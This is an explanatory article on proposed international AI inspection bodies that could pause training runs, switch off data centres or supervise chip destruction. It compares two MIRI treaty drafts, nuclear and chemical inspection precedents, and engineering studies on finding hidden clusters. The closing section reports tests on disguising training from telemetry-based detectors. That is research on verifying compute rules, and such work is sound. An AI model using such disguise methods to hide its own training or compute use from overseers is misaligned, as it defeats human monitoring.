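# International inspection bodies for AI with power to order shutdown or disposal

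## What an AI inspection body with shutdown powers would be

An international inspection body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an organisation that governments set up by agreement to check how AI developers use their computing hardware. In its strongest form, it could also order that hardware switched off, surrendered or destroyed. No such body exists. Accascina observed in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (July 2026) that no multilateral organisation even has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons.

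Support for an "international AI agency" is much wider than support for shutdown powers. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call to create an agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), and OpenAI has backed a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). These proposals mostly concern coordination, standards and oversight. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026, has a similar focus. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as cooperation and governance, and does not include inspection.

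The proposals that do include a power to stop work come largely from people who want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as a likely result of building such a system with present methods. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. It would depend on the consent of the United States and China, which as of mid-November 2026 had no working mechanism even for warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

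The case for an outside authority starts with competition. A company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to rivals that do not. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, as *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out. Governments are in much the same position. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pause that both countries kept would last longer, but neither will keep it for long unless it can tell whether the other is keeping it too. This requires verification, which means establishing, with evidence the other side accepts, whether a party is keeping a commitment.

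### The powers, in order

A body of this kind could have very little authority or a great deal. The possible powers run roughly from the least intrusive to the most:

1. Receive declarations. A government gives the body a register of every large cluster of AI chips on its territory, with locations and serial numbers.
2. Inspect. Staff visit a declared data centre to count chips and measure the power they draw, or go at short notice to a site that another state suspects (a challenge inspection).
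3. Report. Inspectors find a training run that nobody declared, and the body tells its members.
4. Order a pause. A model shows worrying abilities halfway through training, and the body stops the run until it judges that going on is safe.
5. Order equipment switched off. Inspectors cannot work out what a data centre is doing, so the body orders the operator to cut the power and then checks that it stays off.
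6. Supervise destruction. A company crushes surplus chips in front of inspectors, who sign a certificate.
7. Compel a state that refuses. A government will not open a site, and the body calls for sanctions or recommends that other members seize or disable the hardware.

All seven have some counterpart in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters call it illustrative and say they are not well versed in international law.

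Pausing a run and cutting the power to a data centre are both forms of shutdown, which the owner can reverse. Disposal means destroying, removing or permanently disabling equipment so that nobody can use it again. The distinction matters if a state attempts breakout, which means leaving an agreement, openly or in secret, and reaching the forbidden capability before others can stop it. A state with idle chips only has to turn the electricity back on, whereas a state whose chips were destroyed has to find or make new ones, which takes far longer.

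Most international agencies stop at reporting. At the IAEA, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of member states that then makes a formal finding. The Board must report non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases up to that year. The agency can also withdraw its own assistance and suspend a member's privileges, but it cannot close a country's plant. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes the referral as a diplomatic move to put pressure on Iran, whose key nuclear sites the inspectors could no longer enter.

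The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) goes further in one respect, since its inspectors watch states destroy their stockpiles. But the members promised to destroy them in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the inspectors do not decide whether it should happen. An AI body that could choose a particular data centre and order it to shut down would have a power that neither agency holds.

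The body would have no troops, so it could not physically force a state to comply. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, its council can demand that a state give up AI hardware, and can call for sanctions. Member states would carry out any sabotage, seizure or military strike.

### Why chips, and why not weights

Inspectors need something they can find and count. For AI that is usually the AI chip, a specialised processor that developers use in large numbers to train and run models. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because these chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier work requires thousands of them. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Computing capacity is also measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, whoever made the hardware.

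The size of a training run is measured by the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it takes. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip has a rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second, so sixteen of them running continuously at that speed would need about eight years to do that much work. Four thousand would need about twelve days. Real runs fall well short of rated speed, so both would take longer, but the ratio between the two times would be the same. A developer who wants to finish quickly therefore needs thousands of chips, along with a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity, all of which are hard to hide.

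Few firms make the chips, which gives governments another place to intervene. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 working paper in which more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers switch to chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones.

Chips are still less suited to inspection than nerve agents. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of processors can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Finding the chips therefore proves little, so inspectors also need chip-use verification, meaning methods that show what kind of work the chips are doing.

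Model weights are harder to control than chips. They are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector who watches a company delete its weights can confirm that one copy is gone but can't tell how many remain, so a destruction certificate would provide much less assurance for weights than for chips.

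Weights do nothing without hardware to run them, so controlling chips also gives some control over weights, though less than it might seem. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s in their standard 80-gigabyte version have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, just enough to run that trillion-weight model for a small number of users. Chip controls are therefore much better at preventing the next model than at taking back one that has already leaked. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, made a broader form of this objection in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), where he said he thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control.

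### Who must comply, and who inspects

The developer trains the model and must obey the limits. The state signs the agreement, writes the limits into its own law and admits the inspectors. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that an international agency and the signatory governments agree on limits on computation. Each country would make these limits law, and hardware operators would report to both their national agency and the international one.

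An order to stop a training run would normally pass through a government, which must be willing to enforce it on what may be its most valuable company, or on its own army. This system can fail if a developer deceives its government or if the government covers for the developer. Inspectors who find an undeclared data centre may not be able to tell which has happened, though deception by the developer calls for a prosecution, while a government cover-up is a dispute between states.

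Governments already have some of this power within their own countries. By Accascina's account, an American export-control suspension in mid-2026 took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later the US authorities allowed its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. The White House made both decisions. No one has the power to give such an order to the US or Chinese government.

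The inspectorate is the staff who visit sites, take measurements and report on compliance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues distinguish three sources for it. States can inspect each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. For AI, the United States and China would place engineers in each other's data centres. An agreement can also create a new organisation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the OPCW, or use an existing one, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, did with the IAEA. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue for a new inspectorate rather than adding AI to the IAEA's work. The new inspectorate would have trouble hiring. They estimate that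 IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Who supplies the inspectors determines whom they answer to. A government trusts findings from its own inspectors, but third countries have no particular reason to. A neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political, but its director usually answers to an executive council, the small group of member states that governs an agency between full meetings. Powerful states tend to have seats on the council. They also have their own satellites and signals intelligence (called national technical means in arms control), which an agency may rely on for leads. An agency is operationally independent if it can in practice choose its inspections, staff and findings without a state's permission. An agency can be formally granted this independence and still lack it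 when its inspectors try to enter a site.

### Three questions, and what could answer them

Could such a body verify that developers comply? What happened when earlier commissions had powers to inspect, remove and destroy? Can a body be independent of powerful states if it depends on them for money, access and enforcement?

Engineering studies bear on the first question. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in the data centres and another data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run tests without exposing secrets. Such studies can establish whether a measurement would detect cheating, but not whether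 a government would let anyone install the equipment.

Treaty drafts are useful mainly because they specify who would give an order, by what vote and on what evidence, which lets readers look for gaps. But advocates wrote them and no government has negotiated over them, so they are poor evidence of what states would accept.

The only evidence of how states behave when inspectors arrive is historical. The commissions in Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991 had unusually strong powers because the inspected country had lost a war, which is not the situation of the United States or China. The chemical and nuclear agencies depend on states' consent, which makes them a closer political match, but the technology they inspect is less comparable to AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspection rules for chemical weapons from 1997 largely still work, while AI capabilities change every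 6 to 24 months.

Comparing many treaties guards against reading too much into one case. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University scored 31 arms control agreements on six features, including the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors and whether inspections begin automatically or on request. These scores describe the terms states were willing to sign but don't show whether inspectors were actually given access, and they leave out agreements that failed because states could not agree on inspection. Formal models treat inspection as a game between an inspector and a party that might cheat. They can show when that party would benefit from cheating, but their results are only as reliable as their assumptions about what each side wants and knows.

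The only direct evidence of how AI developers treat outside examiners comes from 2025 and 2026. British and American government institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies, so this evidence covers examiners whom the developers chose to admit. It includes no case of an international inspector ordering a data centre to close. It is therefore much better evidence of whether developers would give inspectors access and answer them candidly than of how they would respond to a shutdown order.

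## What the treaty drafts would allow a body to do

Two detailed treaty drafts share most of their wording and list nearly the same powers. They differ mainly in who has to agree before anyone can use those powers. One is the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in September 2025. The other is the agreement that Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, published that November. Both have fifteen articles in the same order, and both ban training runs above a fixed size, place every sizeable cluster of AI chips under monitoring and allow states to use force to stop a violation.

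### Who sits on the council

The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency, structured much like the OPCW. All member states meet at least once a year and have one vote each. They elect ten of the fifteen members of the executive council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) hold the other seats but have no veto. Appointing or removing the director-general requires a two-thirds majority. Challenge inspections and most other decisions require a simple majority.

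Instead of such an agency, the November draft has a Coalition Technical Body, which does the technical work under an executive council with two initial members, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The two countries would together pay the whole regular budget. The council can invite other countries to join its discussions. It could also admit more members later, although MIRI's *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of these two.

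The November draft would give countries other than the United States and China little say. An amendment takes effect as soon as those two agree on it, so it would bind India or France even if they had objected, whereas under the September draft a single member state can defeat an amendment to the main text. A country that disliked the new terms could leave the November treaty, but only after twelve months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its monitored chips.

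Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for this arrangement: the two countries lead the field, a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes, and neither government would trust a finding that its own intelligence services had not checked. They compare their council to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The comparison is loose, because that board can find against a state without the state's consent, as it did with Iran, whereas either member of the two-country council could veto a finding against itself.

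The director-general can act without prior approval only if delay would be dangerous. He or she can then, for up to thirty days, tighten the limits on training, lower the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, or widen the ban on research. In principle, this could make a training run illegal while it was under way. To extend the change, the director-general needs a majority of the council under the September draft and the approval of both governments under the November draft. The November draft is unclear on whether Washington or Beijing could use its general veto to cancel the change on the first day.

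### Pausing a training run

Both drafts ban the largest training runs. Governments must report medium-sized runs in advance, along with the training code. The body can pause one of these medium-sized runs, or a whole class of them, only if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Neither draft defines "worrisome", sets a time limit on the pause or lets the developer appeal it.

The body can pause only the runs it monitors, so it cannot pause a secret run above the limit. A government that discovers such a run on its territory must report it and stop it, and cannot let it resume without the body's approval.

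The drafts differ more over how a medium-sized run begins. Under the September draft, a run is approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days, though the agency can extend its review as often as it likes. Under the November draft, an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the data centre, must each approve the run in writing. A Chinese inspector in Texas could refuse to let an American company start training, and the text gives Washington no way to override the refusal. Pausing a run that has already started is a decision of the technical body, so the United States could veto it. Because China could block an American run only before it starts, Chinese inspectors would have a reason to refuse early, on weak evidence. American inspectors in China would have the same incentive.

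### Switching chips off, destroying them and giving them up

The power to switch off a data centre is broader than the power to pause a run, because under Article VII of both drafts the body only has to conclude that its methods cannot rule out banned work. An honest operator would therefore lose the use of a data centre that is hard to monitor. This could happen often in the early years. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring technology is immature and that, until it improves, chips will probably have to be either powered off or watched by inspectors permanently on site.

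Scher and colleagues' version would also let the council have chips fitted with a remote switch, so that it could disable them if it could not verify compliance. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues included this exception because armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring at all, and they admit that other countries might see it as unfair. The veto protects these sites further. On a natural reading, the United States could block a finding that a Pentagon data centre was unverifiable, and China could do the same for its own army.

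Similarly, if the body cannot track what a chip factory produces, the factory must stop making AI chips until the body can. The council in the November draft could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, to prevent a country from stockpiling them before leaving the treaty.

The drafts cover disposal less than shutdown. Neither body could order a compliant country to destroy working chips. The destruction certificates in Article V are for chips that owners want to scrap. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the body certifies their destruction, and nobody may destroy chips without supervision. Without these rules, a government could report ten thousand chips as scrap and move them to a hidden site. The drafters leave the approved methods of destruction to an annex they have not written.

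If the council finds that a country has broken the rules, Article XI lets it "require relinquishment of AI hardware". The provision consists of those five words and does not specify who would take the chips, where they would go or whether anyone would compensate the owner, who may be a private company that did nothing wrong.

The strictest disposal clause applies to a country that leaves the treaty. During its twelve months' notice, it must send its monitored clusters and its chipmaking equipment abroad to a place the body approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. The clause also relies on a government cooperating when it has least reason to. Their own example is North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite the sanctions that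 followed.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out. The United States and China could install "mutual killswitches" in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips. Chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep working. Governments could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. A killswitch could shut down a superpower's chips without its consent at the time, which no council vote in the November draft can do. It would also let a rival disable a large part of the economy, which may be why they kept to what they call minimal deterrence.

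### A suspected site in China

Suppose American satellites show new power lines at an aluminium smelter in Inner Mongolia that no longer seems to ship any aluminium, and the United States suspects a hidden cluster there. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting smelters because they use about as much electricity as a large data centre. Under either draft, the United States would first notify China, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation did not satisfy the United States, what happened next would depend on the draft.

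| Step | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Order a challenge inspection | Majority of the 15-member council; China has one vote | The United States and China must both agree |
| Choose the inspectors | The United States and China must both approve the team | The same |
| Stop a banned run | China must do it | The same |
| Find a violation and demand the chips | Majority of the council | The United States and China must both agree |
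| Use force | The United States can act alone | The same |
| Condemn the use of force afterwards | Majority of the council | The United States and China must both agree |

Under the September draft, the inspection needs eight votes. China could block it by persuading seven other members to vote against it or abstain. It could more easily prevent a vote by staying away along with five friendly governments, because the council needs ten members present for a quorum.

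If the vote passed, China would have to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from other countries could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. That would make it hard to remove thousands of chips, but 24 hours would be plenty of time to stop a training run and delete the records. China would also have to approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to work with member states on lists of acceptable inspectors to avoid delay, but neither draft has a rule for a government that rejects everyone on the list.

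Under the November draft, neither council member has to abstain when the council discusses that member's own conduct. China could therefore end the process by blocking the inspection, the finding of a violation, the demand for the chips or the call for sanctions. The United States could do the same if the suspected site were in Nevada.

There is still a case for the veto. Major powers will join only if it suits their security interests, as Scher and colleagues point out, and a draft that neither will sign produces no inspections. The veto also doesn't apply to everything. American inspectors would already be working in China's declared data centres, and American satellites would still be watching the rest of the country. If China refused to admit inspectors to the smelter, the United States would learn something from the refusal. But the agreement would only let two rivals watch each other,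 without creating an authority that could shut down either of them.

The November body would have much more power over countries other than the United States and China. If the suspected site were in Brazil, those two could together order an inspection and demand the chips, and Brazil would have no vote. The September draft would require eight votes for the same order. That power would have some value, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the next-closest developer could catch up within a couple of years if only the two leaders stopped. But the body would still be strongest against the countries furthest from building superintelligence.

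### Force without a vote

Article XII of both drafts lets any member state carry out sabotage, seizure and military strikes, which it calls "Protective Actions". The state needs credible evidence that a government or other group, whether or not it belongs to the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to. Force must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, must come after other measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and cannot use the attack to take territory or change a government.

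The state doesn't need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterwards. In the November draft, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The texts are also unfinished. In the September draft, an attack stops when "AIAI" verifies that the threat has gone, but the draft creates no body with that name. The name is probably left over from an earlier version.

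Article II lowers the standard of evidence by treating anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the computation the limit allows. If someone secretly trained a model of that size under the agreement, another state could use the training run as evidence of intent, but would still have to show that force was necessary.

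If China used its veto in the case of the smelter in Inner Mongolia, the United States could still impose sanctions, leave the agreement or attack without anyone's consent. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for disputes in the hope that states will wait for a ruling before they use force. But a ruling may never come if one of the two parties to the dispute can block it. Under the drafts, members would also promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression and not to retaliate. It is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state keeping that promise after missiles had hit its territory.

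The legal basis is doubtful too. Both drafts rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers accept that a state can act before an attack that is clearly imminent, but the drafts extend this idea much further, to the danger from a system that does not exist yet and whose builders may have no hostile intent.

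Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states use force against weapons programmes, but not that it was lawful. The drafters also mention that the UN Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto such a resolution.

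States that signed the agreement would have accepted the possibility of an attack in advance, but Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty. The legal argument for an attack is weakest against countries that never joined, because a treaty cannot remove their rights. Article XII expressly covers these countries.

The drafters' reply is more practical than legal. MIRI expects that governments which came to see superintelligence as a mortal threat would consider attacking anyway, and says the agreement would give them alternatives. Scher and colleagues add that the threat of force makes the other rules effective, and that stating it openly lets the agreement limit it. This is a reasonable argument for having some rules on force, but it doesn't justify letting a state decide for itself that the conditions have been met.

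### Drafts with weaker powers

Some proposals leave shutdown entirely to governments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) starts with the same ban on large training runs as the MIRI drafts but creates no agency. Member states only promise to negotiate one in good faith. Each government must have, and regularly test, an emergency plan for stopping a run just before or after it crosses the limit, or for cutting off online access to a dangerous model. Neither MIRI draft requires such tests, though a government that has never practised shutting down a data centre may not be able to do it quickly.

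Miotti's proposed agency would verify compliance, adjust the limits and study how to control advanced AI. It might eventually lift the ban if it found convincing evidence that it could build such systems safely. Until the agency existed, members would report where their large concentrations of chips were and negotiate rules for letting independent evaluators in. If the United States suspected the smelter, nobody could order China to do anything, but the United States could settle the dispute by negotiation or report China to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

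Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using trade restrictions for international enforcement. National regulators would oversee developers and stop training runs that broke the rules. An International AI Agency would check whether each country's regulation was good enough, an approach often called jurisdictional certification because it certifies countries instead of companies. Under a separate agreement, countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced AI chips. The agency would also promote research and help spread the benefits of AI, giving countries some reason to join besides access to chips.

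Under this arrangement, a country that fails its assessment keeps the chips it has but finds it harder to replace them, so an inspector never has to order a government to close a data centre. Because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, the pressure would build over time. The arrangement would probably work well against countries that import all their chips. It would work less well against China, which has a growing chip industry, and it is not clear who would cut off the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. It would also do little in an emergency, because a country close to a dangerous breakthrough could reach it with the chips it already had.

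Governments could build most of Belfield's proposal from things they already do. He starts with the public institutes that test AI models and the export controls on chips, then adds shared safeguards and trial inspections of data centres. He still expects this to take years or decades. The MIRI drafts also deny chips to those outside the treaty, so in practice they would combine a trade restriction much like Belfield's with powers of inspection, shutdown and force.

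### Objections to granting the powers

The most obvious objection is that no major government wants such an agreement. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a near-disaster, and suggests a gradual route in the meantime. The United States and China would first promise each other not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels, warn each other about major training runs and test inspection methods together before negotiating binding limits. The two countries do not yet have a working channel for serious AI incidents, so even under this plan the shutdown powers are a long way off.

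Critics might also worry that governments would misuse the powers at home. Scher and colleagues accept that central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers could all help an authoritarian government. They answer that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might control it. That answer will only persuade readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon, since for anyone else the agreement adds surveillance to prevent something that may not happen. Scher and colleagues suggest that narrow legal powers and transparency would limit abuse, but leave governments to adopt these safeguards themselves.

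The November draft is milder in places. The September draft would let the agency monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to do restricted research, while the November draft mentions only their employment. The November draft also allows a researcher's own government to supervise interviews with foreign inspectors, in order to prevent misconduct. In a country where people fear the state, that would discourage them from reporting a secret project. Both drafts forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and require members to offer them asylum, but asylum helps only those who manage to leave their country.

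Inspection could also leak secrets. Under the November draft, the technical body could examine the code and all the data for a medium-sized training run, and could ask for copies of the model at different stages. Scher and colleagues list leaks as a risk of their plan, which they would reduce by supervising and logging access and by forbidding inspectors to take data or storage devices away. These measures protect a company from a dishonest inspector, but not from the two governments in charge, the United States and China, because the technical body must pass them everything it receives without filtering it. If a Japanese company declared its training code, both governments could end up with a copy. The September draft protects secrets better, since the agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation.

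Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in the technology, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. But they say people could keep using today's models, and the body could exempt safe work such as medical AI and self-driving cars. To preserve these benefits, they do not propose destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them, even though a country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They judged monitoring feasible enough, and the chips useful enough, to keep them. Keeping the chips allows continued use of existing AI but shortens the warning time, so the plan depends heavily on good monitoring.

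The evidence mostly suggests that the spread of new chips can be controlled, though the Russian researcher Vadim Kozyulin considers the technology's spread too hard to control. According to Scher and colleagues, one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to print them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

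Kozyulin has a stronger case on the chips and models that have already spread. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, and they are unsure whether inspectors could find clusters of around a thousand chips. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. Many of these have publicly available weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them.

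They considered this tolerable because, as of August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence just by running. If later models are, inspectors would have to check what every large cluster was using its models for, as well as whether it was training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect that to be much harder and say it might become impossible.

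## What engineering studies show about checking how chips are used

Nobody can yet verify compliance with rules on what a data centre computes, according to Harack and colleagues, but they forecast that states could do so within a few years. Their forecast already allows for several difficulties. They assume that developers can train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites matter as well as large ones. They also assume that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover without exposing. Verification would still depend on cooperation, because the two sides would have to inspect each other's hardware and then monitor it constantly.

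Harack and colleagues are less confident about agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies, which they rate as unverifiable today and only possibly verifiable after five years of serious effort. This poses a difficulty for a body meant to stop a dangerous training run in time. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to stay hard to verify even after those five years, because the devices move around and militaries keep the details secret.

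Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that an operator's account of its declared work is true, that the models and test results it reports have the properties it claims, that its known data centres do nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

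| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its own work | Inspectors have to trust the chip's supplier and its readings | Tests on real chips, assuming honest readings |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Both sides must vet new equipment | Designs |
| Analogue sensors | Meters outside the chips measure power, while a trusted cluster re-runs some of the declared work | Different kinds of work can use the same energy | Tests on single chips, simulations of data centres |
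| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Precedents in other fields |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | People may lie successfully | Precedents in other fields |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Precedents in other fields |

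In principle, any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented, and several together would compensate for each other's failures. But Baker and colleagues based this on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, not on experiments. They expect cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of open problems. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their findings don't extend to small clusters.

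In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) credit several of the technical ideas to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit: tracking each chip from the factory, re-running declared work, and letting developers prove what they trained without revealing it. The experiments on chips and power use described below all date from 2026.

### Finding the data centres

The most visible sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, analysed how this equipment changes with the size of the site. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, but its building need only cover about 2,000 square metres. A site that size would normally have a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside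 a small building would stand out in a satellite image.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Aircraft and drones would take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures would show the same unremarkable equipment, and a government can refuse to allow the flights.

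There has been one small test, in 2025, when Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They stress that this is a single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records could also help inspectors find data centres, which use a lot of power at a steady rate day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories also have steady loads. A 2023 estimate found between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which inspectors could plausibly check one by one. The same researchers estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The records also belong to electricity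 companies, whose government may be the one under suspicion.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state did try, nobody could confidently rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

### Counting the chips

At a declared site, inspectors could check the chips in the racks against a register of serial numbers. It would be harder to confirm that the register is complete.

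An inspectorate could follow each new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre. TSMC dominates the production of advanced chips, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that such tracking would work today, because a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible and governments could halt production at the few known factories if tracking failed. Their analysis is purely technical and ignores legal and commercial obstacles.

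Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, though it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

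Koopmanschap and Barten treat this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Any actual hidden cluster could be far smaller. If the missing chips were as powerful as H100s, they could be split into 62,500 separate clusters of sixteen, the largest size that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

Most proposals leave another gap by exempting consumer graphics cards. Harack and colleagues note that the best ones are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting them would make an agreement much easier to run, but would leave a good deal of AI work outside it.

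### Telling what the chips are doing: tests on real chips

Training a model leaves physical traces. In each step, the chips run examples through the model, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and then update the weights. Using a finished model, called inference, needs only the first stage. The backward stage takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first, and the update has its own electrical pattern.

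Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce. They recorded nine of these readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine chip models. They then fitted a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines the votes of many decision trees, to the data. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

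Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the detector in response, which produced 20 families of disguise. To imitate an operator with a new trick, they tested the detector on each family after training it on all the others. Average accuracy was 92%, but it fell below 90% for five families and ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest cases. The results also depend on the operator being unable to falsify the readings. A customer renting chips in someone else's data centre could not easily falsify them. A government or company that owns the data centre controls the software that reports the readings, so the chips would need protection built into the hardware.

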